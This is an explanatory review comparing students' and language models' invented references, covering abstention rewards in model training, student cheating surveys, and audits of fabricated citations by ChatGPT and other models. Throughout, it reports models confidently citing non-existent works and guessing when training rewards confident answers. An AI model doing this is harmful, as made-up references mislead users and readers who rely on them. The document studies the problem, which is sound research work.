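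Suppose a model answers a question four times. One answer is right, one is false and two are "I don't know". If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores −1, the average is −0.5. The false answer and both abstentions score 0.5 below the average, so training discourages all three equally. If an abstention scores 0 instead, the average is 0, so training discourages the false answer but neither encourages nor discourages the abstentions.

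*TruthRL* (2025) compared these two schemes. The model quickly stopped abstaining almost entirely with the two-way reward, but continued to abstain on a meaningful share of questions with the three-way reward. This is better evidence than a comparison of benchmarks because the experimenters changed the reward and the guessing changed with it.

The three-way reward has its own problem, which *KARL* (2026) describes. Suppose the four answers are three falsehoods and one "I don't know". The average reward is now −0.75, so the abstention scores above average and training makes it more likely. Early in training, such groups had the most influence on whether the model learned to abstain. The model abstained more and more and stopped trying possible answers, so it never discovered those it could have got right, and it did not recover. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026)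 describes a similar collapse in training that penalises errors.

Researchers have tried several ways to address this. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for abstaining could reduce wrong answers significantly without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which studies models that search for information, makes the reward for abstaining depend on the question. A model gets roughly 0.2 for abstaining if it has an 80 per cent chance of answering correctly, and 0.9 if it has a 10 per cent chance. The training also adjusts this reward when the model's behaviour starts to collapse.

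No ordinary exam works like this, because the examiner would have to know in advance how likely each student was to answer each question correctly, and offer each student a different mark for leaving it blank.

*When Silence Is Golden* (2026) takes a simpler approach to questions about time. Some of the training questions have no answer, and the model gets a full point for replying "No Answer" to those and nothing for giving that reply to the others. A model could be trained the same way on requests for references, including some like the one for articles about homocysteine and vitamin K, where the right response is that there are none. Somebody would first have to establish that no such articles exist, which is harder than checking a date.

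These experiments mostly use questions with short answers that a program can mark. They show that the reward affects how often a model guesses, and that finding the right reward is difficult. They leave open how often the same training would stop a model from inventing an article in a literature review.

### Learning to bluff from people

Another explanation is that models and students both guess because of what people admire. *Humility and hallucinations* (2026), an opinion piece in the student newspaper The Bachelor, argues that reliable informants are valuable because we depend on other people for most of what we know. But we can't easily tell who is reliable, so we reward confidence instead. On this view, language models "bullshit with unwarranted confidence because they were trained on us".

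Schliesser made a similar suggestion in *What CHATGPT Reveals about the Collapse of Political/Corporate Support for Humanities/Higher Education* (2023), soon after ChatGPT appeared. ChatGPT had invented publications by him. He thought people would quickly come to trust it if it guessed less and admitted ignorance more, but added that people may not often admit ignorance in conversation either. He also blamed universities, where students can pass courses by writing "passable paragraphs" that show no understanding.

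There are two claims here. The first is that models imitate the bluffing in their training text. The second is that people, including those who rate a model's answers in post-training, prefer confident answers. This second claim resembles the argument about exams, with human approval in place of marks.

The claim about imitation is weaker, at least for references. Most bibliographies in the training text probably list real works and weren't written as bluffs, but a model trained on accurate bibliographies can still produce false ones. Kalai and colleagues' theorem likewise assumes training text without any falsehoods. So a model can make things up without any bullshit in its training text, though a lot of it would presumably make the problem worse.

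People's silence when they don't know an answer might affect models more than their bluffing does. Someone who doesn't know Adam Kalai's birthday doesn't usually say so online. The training text therefore contains many answers and relatively few abstentions, even if everyone who answered was honest and well informed. But the theorem also covers training text that includes abstentions, so adding more of them wouldn't completely solve the problem.

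The idea that people reward confidence is more promising, because raters' preferences affect training directly. It is also easier to test, since researchers can check whether raters prefer a confident false answer to an admission of ignorance. The Bachelor piece and Schliesser's post offer arguments and anecdotes but no such measurements.

### Knowing that one is in an exam

A student knows that she is sitting an exam and usually knows how the examiner will mark it. Ivy, who listed a plausible report by Jill Thompson without caring whether it existed, might tell a friend that she hadn't read anything on young drivers. Kalai and colleagues accept that students and models differ in this way, saying that people learn outside school the value of admitting uncertainty, whereas models are always in "test-taking" mode.

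The open-rubric experiment reduces the difference between models and students, since models abstained more when the question stated the scoring rule. But ordinary users don't state one. A doctor who asks for references on homocysteine doesn't specify a three-point penalty for a false one, so the model has to respond without information about how much an error matters.

"For the same reason" is also ambiguous. A student may guess because she has worked out that guessing can raise her mark, whereas a model may guess because guesses earned higher scores during training. The model needn't have worked anything out or want a high score. The same scoring rule favours guessing in both cases, but this doesn't mean that students and models have the same motive.

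Guessing on a multiple-choice exam also differs morally from making up a reference. Guessing isn't dishonest, and some exam instructions encourage it. But a writer who cites a source is telling the reader that it exists, and the Toronto student faced a tribunal because he had allegedly invented two sources.

### A bibliography is not a multiple-choice test

A multiple-choice guess can earn marks because it might be right. An invented reference is almost never right, so it earns marks only when the marker doesn't look it up.

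Suppose Leo needs a fifth source, which would earn him one mark, and invents a report by Thompson. There is a one in ten chance that the marker will check it, in which case he loses *L* marks. His expected gain is 0.9 − 0.1*L*, so he expects to gain if the penalty is less than 9 marks. If the marker checks half the references, he expects to gain only if the penalty is less than 1 mark. The chance that Thompson really wrote such a report hardly affects this calculation.

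This fits Petrocelli's finding about the expectation of being let off better than it fits Kalai and colleagues' arithmetic, which assumes accurate marking. They do mention that some benchmarks use language models as markers, which may occasionally accept a false answer. Leo also risks a misconduct charge, which could lose him far more than 9 marks. Presumably students who invent sources think a check is very unlikely, or don't think about it at all.

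A student can also leave one item out of a bibliography and still submit the rest. Leo could list four real sources and lose one mark. Similarly, a chatbot that finds only three suitable articles when a user has asked for five can list those three. Kalai and colleagues' framework doesn't capture this well, because it counts a response with one falsehood as an error, just like a response with five. They acknowledge that hallucination in open-ended answers should be treated as a matter of degree.

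### Errors that a penalty would not prevent

A model whose confidence is accurate would still make mistakes under the new scoring. With a threshold of 0.75, it should answer every question on which it is 80 per cent sure, and one in five of those answers will be wrong. A higher threshold would prevent more of these errors, but the model would also withhold more right answers.

Sources disagree about whether hallucinations could ever disappear. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* reports that OpenAI says hallucinations will always be part of language models. Kalai and colleagues say they are inevitable only for models that have had pre-training alone. They point out that one could easily build a system that never hallucinates by giving it a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would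 be of little use for writing a literature review.

Letting a model search doesn't remove the incentive to guess either. If it searches for an article and finds nothing, its expected score on a right-or-wrong test is still higher if it invents one than if it reports that it found nothing. The difference is very small if the marker checks the reference, and much larger if she doesn't.

Penalties for wrong answers work least well when a model is confidently wrong, because it will answer at any threshold below its own confidence. The models that scored below zero on SimpleQA had this problem, since they were given the scoring rule and still answered too often.

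Some of these confident errors come from the training text. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, had no independent notion of truth. It counted a statement as a fact if the source of the training text contained it, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinated only when it produced something that wasn't in Wikipedia. The later version separates valid statements from errors but assumes that the training text has no errors, although real training text does. A model that has learned the non-existent Van der Geer paper may assign a probability of more than 90 per cent to its existence, and would then cite it even at a penalty of 9 points.

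## What students do when they make up references

If students invent references because a full bibliography gets better marks than a short one, we would expect quite a few to do it. Researchers have surveyed students about false bibliographies since the 1960s, and a minority has always admitted to something, but it is hard to tell exactly what.

### What students admit

In 1964, William Bowers published the first large survey of cheating in American colleges. He gave almost 6,000 students at 99 colleges a list of acts that might count as dishonest and asked which ones they had committed. One of the acts was "'padding' a few items on a bibliography". From the early 1990s, Donald McCabe of Rutgers University repeated and extended the survey. His *Cheating among college and university students* (McCabe, 2005) drew on answers from over 80,000 students and 12,000 teachers in the United States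 and Canada, all from the previous three years.

In 2012, McCabe and his colleagues compared Bowers's figures with their own. Over about fifty years, between 9 and 35 per cent of students had admitted padding, depending on the survey. For 2002 to 2010, the figure was 13 per cent at four-year colleges without honour codes and 9 per cent at two-year colleges. Students at the four-year colleges also admitted more cheating overall. McCabe and his colleagues suggested that some students on vocational courses at two-year colleges might care less about grades. They had no direct evidence for this, though it would fit the explanation that students pad to get better marks.

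Ruderman and Kiss (2006), in *Academic Integrity in Undergraduate Life at Duke University*, report that the share of Duke students beyond their first year who admitted "fabricating or falsifying a bibliography" fell from 29 per cent in 1995 to 19 per cent in 2000 and 10 per cent in 2005. Duke brought in a new honour code in 2003, but the rate had already fallen by a third by 2000. Only 31 per cent of the students invited to take the 2005 online survey did so, and those who had made up sources may well have been less likely to respond. Students may also worry more about being traced through an online survey than through an anonymous paper one, so some of the fall could be in their willingness to admit fabrication.

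Teachers seem to see more made-up references than students admit to. Bleeker analysed McCabe's surveys in 2008 and found that 16 per cent of community college staff had seen students fabricate or falsify a bibliography more than once, while only 2 per cent of community college students said they had done it more than once. Students may well underreport, but the gap doesn't prove it, because each teacher sees many students. If 2 per cent of students do this repeatedly, a teacher with 100 students has an 87 per cent chance of teaching at least one of them, so 16 per cent is surprisingly low.

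### What the question meant

These figures don't measure how many students invented a reference. In articles from 1993 and 1997, McCabe and Linda Treviño called the act "fabricating or falsifying a bibliography". In 2012, McCabe and his colleagues went back to Bowers's word "padding" and explained it as adding citations that the student had not used in the paper.

Padding and "fabricating or falsifying" are different acts, but McCabe may have used both descriptions for the same answers. Ruderman and Kiss give a rate of 13 per cent for "fabricating or falsifying" at colleges without honour codes in McCabe's 2005 survey. The 2012 figure for padding, which covers four-year colleges without codes from 2002 to 2010, is also 13 per cent.

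Students could read either phrase in several ways. Here is how four students might plausibly answer:

| What the student did | Admits "padding"? | Admits "fabricating or falsifying"? | Invented a work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made up a report | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Listed a real book without opening it | Yes | Possibly | No |
| Read a real book but didn't cite it in the essay | Possibly | Probably not | No |
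| Changed the date of an old article to make it look current | Probably not | Yes | No |

Bowers also asked about "a few items", so a student who had made up only one might honestly have said no.

The word "bibliography" also causes confusion. The style guide of the American Psychological Association (APA) distinguishes a reference list, which contains only works the paper cites, from a bibliography, which can include background reading. The *Chicago Manual of Style* also lets writers include works in a bibliography that they consulted but didn't cite. The third student in the table has done nothing wrong if her instructor asked for a bibliography in Chicago style, but she may have broken the rules if the instructor wanted a reference list.

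News reports sometimes blurred the categories further. The Observer's *research examines cheating* (2005) reported that 42 per cent of students in McCabe's latest survey admitted to "written cheating". That category covered plagiarism as well as fabricating a bibliography, so most of those students may never have fabricated one.

College rules give students little guidance on false citations. New Jersey's public colleges and universities have 29 conduct policies for undergraduates, and roughly a third don't mention false citations. Among those that do, Rowan College of South Jersey's policy gives only one example, citing a source that doesn't exist. Kean University forbids listing sources "in a bibliography or other report not used". Ocean County College goes further and treats it as fabrication to list a source in the bibliography without citing it in the text, which the main style guides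 allow.

Rowan University's policy is the clearest of these, because it lists non-existent sources and unused sources as separate offences. Camden County College seems to have tried to do something similar in its 2023 handbook but left out some words, so one of its examples of fabrication is "Listing sources on a works cited page or in a reference list."

Some universities deliberately use the same word for inventing references and for padding a bibliography with real ones. York University's *Padding Your Bibliography* tells students that listing works they haven't consulted is a form of "falsification and fabrication". This is reasonable as a warning, since both acts mislead the marker about the student's research. But a student who learned the word that way could admit to "fabricating a bibliography" without having made up a book.

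### Looking the references up

A more direct method is to take student essays and try to find every source they cite. Several researchers did something like this before ChatGPT existed, although they were studying which sources students choose, not looking for made-up ones.

Davis and Cohen (2001), in *The effect of the Web on undergraduate citation behavior 1996–1999*, examined term papers in microeconomics. When they checked the web addresses in 2000, only 55 per cent of those from 1999 and 18 per cent of those from 1996 led to the right document. Web pages move or disappear, and students mistype addresses, so these figures don't show how many sources students invented. In the follow-up study, *The Effect of the Web on Undergraduate Citation Behavior*, 65 per cent of web citations from 2000 led straight to the document. Students first submitted their papers electronically that year, so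 they could presumably copy an address without retyping it.

The same problem affected a much larger project on first-year writing at 16 American colleges. According to Jamieson's *What the Citation Project Tells Us About Information Literacy in College Composition*, the researchers collected papers between 2008 and 2010 and needed to read every source each paper listed. To get 174 usable papers, they had to reject 171 others because they couldn't retrieve all the sources. Some sources were in databases open only to the student's own college, or behind expensive paywalls. Others were listed with web addresses that contained typing errors or no longer worked.

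Jamieson warns against blaming this on students' dishonesty, and points to a 2014 study of legal citations. Of 1,002 web addresses sampled from three Harvard law journals, 70 per cent no longer led to the cited information, nor did about half of the 555 addresses in published US Supreme Court opinions. The Court's sources were presumably real, so it was not unreasonable for the Toronto student's father to offer a similar explanation for the missing sources.

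The most informative check is *Making Sense of Student Source Selection*, which examined 712 references from first-year composition papers that students at three public universities wrote in 2019. The researchers tried to find each work online or in WorldCat, a shared catalogue of library holdings, to learn who had written it, how it had been edited and why it had been published. They could document this for 98.88 per cent of the references, or all but eight.

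At most about 1 per cent of the references were to invented works, if the researchers would have noticed such works. Some or all of the eight may have been real works that the student described badly or web pages that no longer existed. But the researchers might have missed an entry that credited a real professor with a non-existent article in a real journal, because they could still have documented the professor's credentials and the journal's editing.

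The share of students who listed an untraceable reference may also differ from the 1 per cent of references that were untraceable. The sample came from 71 papers. If the eight references were in eight different papers, 11 per cent of the students had listed one, but if they were all in one paper, only one student had. These students had also agreed to let researchers study their work, and a student who planned to invent a source would have had a good reason to decline.

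So the surveys and the checks don't contradict each other, since 13 per cent of students could have padded a bibliography at some point even if only a very small share of references were invented.

### Quotas and deadlines

Source quotas and deadlines might lead a student to fill a gap. Jamieson notes that many assignments require a set number of sources of particular types, often one book and at least two journal articles. York University says students may be tempted to pad "when time is short". In *It’s What’s on the Inside That Counts*, Rosenzweig, Lambert and Thill (2021) describe a scene familiar to many librarians, in which a student turns up shortly before the deadline with a finished draft and asks for a few more articles to reach the quota.

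One college instructor who teaches public speaking describes setting a minimum number of sources and penalising students who don't reach it, because encouragement and teaching aren't always enough. Many students respond by learning to support their claims, but others just want to reach the number and finish quickly, so they list works they didn't use in the speech. The instructor thinks some of them don't realise that a false citation carries a much heavier penalty than having too few sources.

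This is close to the case of Leo, who had four sources and needed a fifth. But the students in this account padded their lists with sources they hadn't used, and the instructor doesn't say they made any up. The account also relies on one instructor's experience and guesses about the students' reasons.

The quotas may still be worth having, since Davis found that students cited more scholarly sources when the professor set clear rules and enforced them. But a rule strict enough to send most students to the library also gives the others a reason to pad their reference lists.

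Rosenzweig and colleagues tested whether students pad their reference lists to satisfy such rules. For each of the 712 references, they counted how often the student cited it in the text. The students never cited 100 of them (14 per cent). The researchers call these "ghost sources", but nearly all of them were real works, unlike the ghost references that chatbots produce.

Rosenzweig and colleagues found no evident pattern in the ghosts, and concluded that the data dispel the notion that procrastinating students pick scholarly sources just to impress. Peer-reviewed articles by academics made up 47 of the 100 ghosts, but they were also the most common type of source overall. Together with professional journalism, the other type that librarians usually recommend, they accounted for 63 per cent of the ghosts and 55 per cent of all the references, a difference that could easily be chance.

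That conclusion goes too far. A student who needs one more source of any kind can list a website, and this ghost source would look like the rest of her bibliography. Some of the 100 may also have been works that students read and then didn't need. A citation in the text also doesn't prove that the student made real use of the source. *They Found It—Now Do They Bother?*, a study of another first-year writing course, found that students could find peer-reviewed articles but integrated them poorly, if they used them at all, and suggested that students "tack on" outside sources. An article that a student mentions once, in a sentence that would have been the same without it, may be padding too.

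Many students at one of the three universities seem to have handed in a short reference list and accepted the consequences. The university asked for a minimum of 10 to 12 sources, at least eight of them scholarly, but the sampled papers from there had about nine references on average. Individual instructors could add their own instructions, so the minimum may have varied in practice.

Students can also pick up a false reference without inventing it. Davis mentions a literature class in which 42 per cent of the internet citations pointed to other student papers on the web. A student who copies references from someone else's essay also copies any mistakes and inventions in them, as apparently happened with "H. Tribune".

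### Bluffing without a source

Studies of student bluffing suggest that a good bluffer seldom needs a made-up reference. In a 1963 essay about Harvard exams, William Perry distinguished "cow", listing facts without understanding what they are for, from "bull", discussing ideas and points of view without any facts. His main example was a student who sat an exam for a course he hadn't taken and did very well on the essay question. Perry had some sympathy with bull, because a student who can produce it has at least learned how people in the subject think.

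Carson's exam student, who wrote only true things that didn't answer the question, produced something like cow. An invented reference doesn't fit well as either cow or bull. It has the precise detail of cow, but the detail is false, and a marker can look it up. Staying general is a safer way for students skilled at bull to hide that they haven't done the reading, so invented references probably appear mainly where the assignment demands specific sources, as a bibliography does.

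Smagorinsky and colleagues (2010) came closer to observing bluffing as it happens. They recorded a pupil in her last year of high school thinking aloud while she wrote an essay on *Much Ado About Nothing*, and analysed where she was bullshitting. This is a better way to learn about a writer's attitude to truth than reading the finished essay or using a questionnaire months later. But they studied only one pupil, and her difficulty was finding something to say about a play. A recording of a student who needed one more source for an essay would be more useful here.

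Jerrim, Parker and Shure (2019) used a much larger sample, from an international survey that asked 15-year-olds how well they knew various mathematical concepts. Three of the concepts, including "declarative fraction", did not exist, but some pupils claimed to know them. This is called overclaiming, and it resembles making up a reference because the pupil vouches for something that doesn't exist.

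However, the survey supplied the terms, so pupils only had to tick a box rather than invent anything. Some may have been thinking of a real term with a similar name, which would make them more like Maya, who misremembered a real report, than like Leo. The pupils who did bluff weren't doing it for a grade, because the survey carried no marks. They may have wanted to look knowledgeable, or felt that they ought to know the terms, as Petrocelli's participants felt they ought to have an opinion about Jim. If so, changing the marking scheme would not stop all bluffing.

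### Publications that the applicant never wrote

In the United States, medical graduates apply for residencies, which are training posts in hospitals, and publications help an application. Since the 1990s, several teams of researchers have looked up the articles listed by applicants for residencies and similar posts. They could not find some of the articles, and others existed but did not name the applicant as an author.

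This differs from making up a source for an essay, because the applicant is claiming to have written the article rather than citing it to support a claim about medicine. He is in a very good position to know whether he wrote it, so an honest slip like Maya's is harder to believe. It is still possible, since an applicant might list an article as forthcoming and the journal might later reject it. The article also can't be a plausible guess about what somebody else may have published, so Ivy's half-belief in the Thompson report has no real counterpart here. If the article never existed, the applicant almost certainly lied.

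The reward also differs, since an essay writer may gain a mark for a fifth source, while a false publication might help someone into a career. These studies show that educated people sometimes invent bibliographic details when a lot depends on it and few people check. They provide little evidence of how often students do so in ordinary essays.

### References that students get from chatbots

Since late 2022, chatbots have been able to write a student's whole bibliography, so a student can hand in a false reference without inventing it, copying it from another student or misremembering anything. Good figures on how often such references reach a marker are hard to find, partly because surveys tend to cover AI use in general.

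*Survey on Undergraduate Student Use of Generative AI* reports answers from 250 undergraduates at Farmingdale State College in New York, collected in spring 2024. About a quarter had never used generative AI. Twenty answered further questions about copying its responses straight into an assignment. Participation was voluntary, and some students may have hesitated to admit something their instructors prohibited. The survey gives no rate for false references, and one can't be worked out from the number who copied text, because a student may copy a paragraph without references or ask only for a reading list.

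The survey is more informative about what students understood. Many who considered their use of AI ethical treated AI as an academic source and compared it with Google, Wikipedia, textbooks or journal articles. Someone who thinks of ChatGPT as a search engine has no particular reason to suspect that a reference is made up. But other students knew that AI could be inaccurate, and one wanted the college to teach new students how to make sure it "isn't hallucinating".

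Students who hand in a chatbot's false reference can therefore be in very different positions. Some believe the work exists, so they may have been careless but are not lying about its existence. Others know that chatbots invent references and decide not to check, which is much closer to Ivy's indifference. That indifference is probably more common now that a program supplies the author and title. A student who looks the work up, finds nothing and hands in the reference anyway is in the same position as Leo.

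In all three cases, the student may also give a false impression of having read the work.

Universities don't always separate students who invent references from students who trust references a chatbot made up. *Why fabricating references is a big deal* (2025), a notice to students at Edith Cowan University (ECU) in Australia, warns that generative AI often makes up references and that students are responsible for what they submit. It calls making up sources "fabrication", a serious form of misconduct, and says that using fake references is dishonest about the research behind the work. A rule like this is easy to apply because the marker needn't find out where a reference came from, but a count of "fabrication" cases under it would include both kinds of student.

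Some students may copy a machine-made reference from a published paper without using a chatbot themselves. According to a press article reposted on Seenthis, students and academics assume such references are reliable without checking them, much as people once did with the Van der Geer paper.

A new survey with McCabe's question would have the same problem. A student who had pasted in ten false references from ChatGPT could sincerely say that she had never fabricated a bibliography. Someone checking her essay would catch all ten, but couldn't tell whether she had made them up herself. The number of false references in student work could rise sharply even as fewer students invented them, since a student short of a source can now ask a chatbot for one. Essays and surveys from before November 2022 are still the best evidence of what students do without chatbots, though nobody designed them to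 answer this question.

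## How language models come to cite works that do not exist

Made-up references are easier to count in language models than in students, because a researcher can ask a model for dozens of bibliographies and look up every entry, without relying on anyone to admit to inventing them.

### Rates in tests

Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, asked two versions of ChatGPT for short literature reviews with at least five scholarly sources each. The 42 topics were typical of first-year writing courses and included the purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit. Walters and Wilder ran the test in April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4.

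The 84 reviews listed 636 works. Walters and Wilder counted a work as real if they could find one with roughly the same title and authors, even if the journal or year was wrong. By this standard, 55 per cent of GPT-3.5's references and 18 per cent of GPT-4's were to works that don't exist. The rate depended heavily on the type of work:

| Type of work cited | Non-existent, GPT-3.5 | Non-existent, GPT-4 |
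|---|---|---|
| Journal articles | 73% | 18% |
| Books | 23% | 8% |
| Book chapters | 70% | 70% |
| Websites | 50% | 10% |

There were only 33 chapters, but the difference between chapters and books is large. A book is sold, reviewed and catalogued under its own title, so its title probably appears in the training text far more often than the title of any chapter in it.

Twelve of GPT-3.5's 42 reviews listed fewer than the required five works, and some students also handed in short reference lists. Another GPT-3.5 review included a note that its entries were samples and "not meant to represent actual sources".

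Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, ran a similar test on GPT-4o in June 2025, with six reviews on mental disorders. Of the 176 references, 35 were to works that don't exist, 64 were to real works but had at least one error, and 77 were real and correct. So 56 per cent were made up or contained errors, less than the "nearly two-thirds" given in the paper's conclusions.

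Models may have improved in the two years between the tests, even though GPT-4 made up 18 per cent of its references and GPT-4o made up 20 per cent. Linardon and colleagues, who tested GPT-4o, chose more specialised topics, asked for at least 20 references per review and preferred recent ones.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) compared ten models that couldn't search, using nearly 70,000 references. The share that a program failed to match with a real work ranged from 11 per cent for GPT-5-mini to 57 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of the ten are small, cheap models, so the rates for each company's best would probably differ. Newer models weren't always better than older ones, as Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5, which had a rate of 49 per cent. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family. For example, GPT-5-nano's rate was twice that of GPT-5-mini.

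Naser's figures are probably too high. Another model searched the web for 75 of the references that the program had classed as hallucinated and found that eight were real. The published rates also seem to count "probable" matches as hallucinations, although 71 of 75 such matches turned out to be real.

Naser also put the same questions to the models without asking for references, and none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. He concludes that prompts induce the hallucination and that it isn't intrinsic to the models. But the fact that models don't usually give references unless asked doesn't explain why so many of the references they do give are false.

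Rates of made-up references can be lower for the public version of ChatGPT. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* used questions based on the guidelines of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Of 2,736 references, 195 (7 per cent) were to works that do not exist, and fewer than half were correct in every detail. An earlier study of GPT-4o mini, based on the academy's guideline on hip fractures, found a rate of 7.9 per cent. The two studies used different guidelines, prompts and browsing conditions, so we can learn little about progress by comparing them.

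### False references in research papers

These tests measure what models produce. Audits of research papers come closer to measuring what people publish, but people also cite untraceable works without chatbots. Agaimy (2025), in *Fictional biomedical bibliographies in the Era of ChatGPT*, recalls "Dr. O. Úplavici", a fictional author with the dates 1887–1938. "O úplavici" is Czech for "on dysentery", so somebody apparently mistook a title for a name. Auditors therefore need to know how many references were untraceable before chatbots existed.

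Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated this from 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from three preprint archives and PubMed Central, a collection of published biomedical articles. A program looked for each title in two large databases. A language model then removed entries that didn't seem to be academic works, and the researchers searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

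The share of references they couldn't match was fairly stable until late 2022. They treat that earlier share as the normal rate of garbled entries and gaps in the databases, and count only the rise above it as hallucination. By August 2025, the rise was 0.21 per cent of references on bioRxiv (biology), 0.27 per cent in PubMed Central, 0.39 per cent on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) and 1.91 per cent on SSRN (social science and law). Assuming these trends continued to the end of the year, they estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

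This method can't identify which individual references are false, or show that a chatbot produced them. Databases take time to add new works, which could inflate the figures for the latest months, although the Google Scholar search should have found many of those works. The rate was higher in papers and fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing, which is the best evidence that language models are responsible.

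Most of the affected papers had only a few unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. We would expect this if authors were adding a few references from a chatbot to lists they had mostly compiled themselves. This practice would also help explain why the rates in papers are so much lower than in tests.

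Researchers who cited non-existent works tended to be less experienced. On arXiv, the last-named author on a paper with such citations had published 62 per cent fewer papers before 2023 than the last-named author on a comparable paper. Zhao and colleagues suggest that less experienced researchers know the literature less well, so spotting a false reference takes them more effort. Editors and reviewers often miss false references too. In a sample of bioRxiv preprints, 85 per cent of the hallucinated references remained in the versions that journals published.

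Other audits count papers with false references instead of the references themselves, which gives much higher percentages. If one reference in 250 were false and the false ones were scattered at random, about 18 per cent of papers with 50 references would contain at least one. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) reports an investigation that sampled 300 papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, and found at least one AI hallucination in 60 of them.

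The Language Closet's *The growing problem of fake citations in academia* describes a broader check by the journal *Nature*, which took a sample of 4,000 publications from 2025 and manually checked the 100 most suspicious. Of these, 65 contained at least one invalid reference. *Nature* estimated that as many as 110,000 of the year's 7 million publications were affected. Scaling up 65 in 4,000 gives about the same number, but this assumes that the other 3,900 publications had no invalid references, so the true figure could be higher. However, human error may account for some of the 65.

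### Familiar and obscure topics

Linardon and colleagues chose three disorders that differ in how well known they are and how much research exists on them. Depression is the best known and the most studied, followed by binge eating disorder and then body dysmorphic disorder, in which people become preoccupied with imagined or slight flaws in their appearance. GPT-4o wrote a general review of each disorder and a specialised one on digital treatments. The number of non-existent works in each review was:

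| Disorder | General review | Specialised review | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 1 of 35 | 3 of 33 | 6% |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 | 11 of 24 | 28% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 | 4 of 17 | 29% |

GPT-4o invented far fewer references on depression than on the other two disorders. It also got the details of real works right more often. Of the real works it cited on depression, 41 of 64 had no errors, compared with 10 of 34 on body dysmorphic disorder. (The abstract misprints the 10 as 20.)

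The effect of specialisation is less clear. The specialised review had a much higher rate of non-existent works for binge eating disorder but a lower rate for body dysmorphic disorder. Chance could easily produce such a difference, because there was only one review of each type per disorder. Even the comparison between disorders uses only two reviews of each, and the references within a review aren't independent of one another.

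Naser found a similar pattern with many more references. When the prompt asked for "recent and influential" works, 74 per cent of the references were unmatched, compared with 55 per cent for "seminal and foundational" works. Both figures are well above the overall rate of 42 per cent, so they must come from a subset of the data, but all ten models did worse on recent works. Authors have had less time to cite a recent work, and a model's training may have ended before it came out.

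High rates also appear in narrow medical specialties. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* covers neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. Of the references from GPT, 27 per cent were to works that do not exist, compared with 50 per cent of those from xAI's chatbot Grok. These rates are far above the 7 per cent in orthopaedics, but the studies differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to the specialty alone.

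### Putting a reference together

Suppose a model has no search tool and has learned nothing about any trial of a smartphone app for body dysmorphic disorder. If someone asks for one, the model might put together a reference as follows. I invented the two researchers, but the journal is real.

1. **Form.** The training text contains an enormous number of bibliographies, so the model has learned that a surname comes first, then initials, a year, a title and a journal.
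2. **Authors.** A psychologist called Hartley has written a lot about the disorder. Her name often appears near the disorder's name in the training text, so it is a likely start. She often publishes with someone called Osei, so that is a likely second name.
3. **Year.** Most research on smartphone apps is fairly recent, so 2021 is plausible.
4. **Title.** Papers on new treatments often have titles like "App-based attention training for body dysmorphic disorder: A pilot trial".
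5. **Journal.** *JMIR Mental Health* publishes many studies of digital treatments. Its volume number goes up by one each year and reached 12 in 2025, so the model may correctly give volume 8 for 2021.
6. **DOI.** The first half of a DOI identifies the publisher, and the model can learn it from other articles in the journal. The second half is a number that can't be worked out from the rest of the reference, so the model produces one of about the right length.

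In this example, the journal, the volume and half of the DOI are correct, and Hartley and Osei are real people, but they never wrote the article. The parts fit together because the model generates each one to suit those before it. After "Hartley", it produces a title that Hartley might well have used. A reader who knows the field may find the reference convincing because its parts fit together.

The test results agree with this account. Every reference Walters and Wilder collected was in American Psychological Association style, and the real and false ones had the same kinds of small formatting errors. Only 2 per cent of the non-existent articles were credited to non-existent journals. Linardon and colleagues followed the DOIs of 33 made-up references and found that 21 led to real but unrelated articles and 12 didn't work. One would expect this if the numbers were guessed, since many possible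 numbers are already in use. The false PubMed numbers that ChatGPT gave Alkaissi and McFarlane also belonged to unrelated papers.

Prediction alone can reproduce a reference exactly if the model has seen it often enough. Suppose a title has six points where the wording could vary. If the model gives the right word a probability of 99 per cent at each point, it will write the whole title correctly about 94 per cent of the time. If the probability is 40 per cent, it will do so only about 0.4 per cent of the time. Walters and Wilder thought instead that if ChatGPT relied only on prediction, all of its references might be false or wrong, and they suggested that the software may try to recognise references and copy them exactly.

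A famous paper is like the first case, and a paper whose details appear once or never in the training text is more like the second. Lowering the temperature so that the model always picks the most likely word would make it give the same reference each time, but those words may still form a title that nobody has used.

This also helps explain why comparing models' answers is a useful check. Naser found that when at least three models cited the same work, it was real about 96 per cent of the time. Models trained on similar text tend to agree on a famous paper, but their guesses are less likely to match because names and titles can be combined in many ways.

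Some made-up references name people who do not exist. Zhao and colleagues found that the authors named in hallucinated references were 22 per cent less likely than those in real ones to match any known researcher. When the names did match, the researchers had on average 69 per cent more publications and 58 per cent more citations than those credited in comparable real references. This makes sense if a model tends to produce names that it has seen often, as with Hartley, who is credited with the app trial because she has written so much else.

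### Known and unknown names

Two studies of models' internal workings help explain why a model writes a reference instead of declining to give one.

A language model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks such a list down into a small number of simpler patterns, usually called features, and researchers can often tell what a feature responds to. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this method on Gemma 2, a family of small models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

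Across all four categories, one feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. The second responded to the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and to the nonexistent Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

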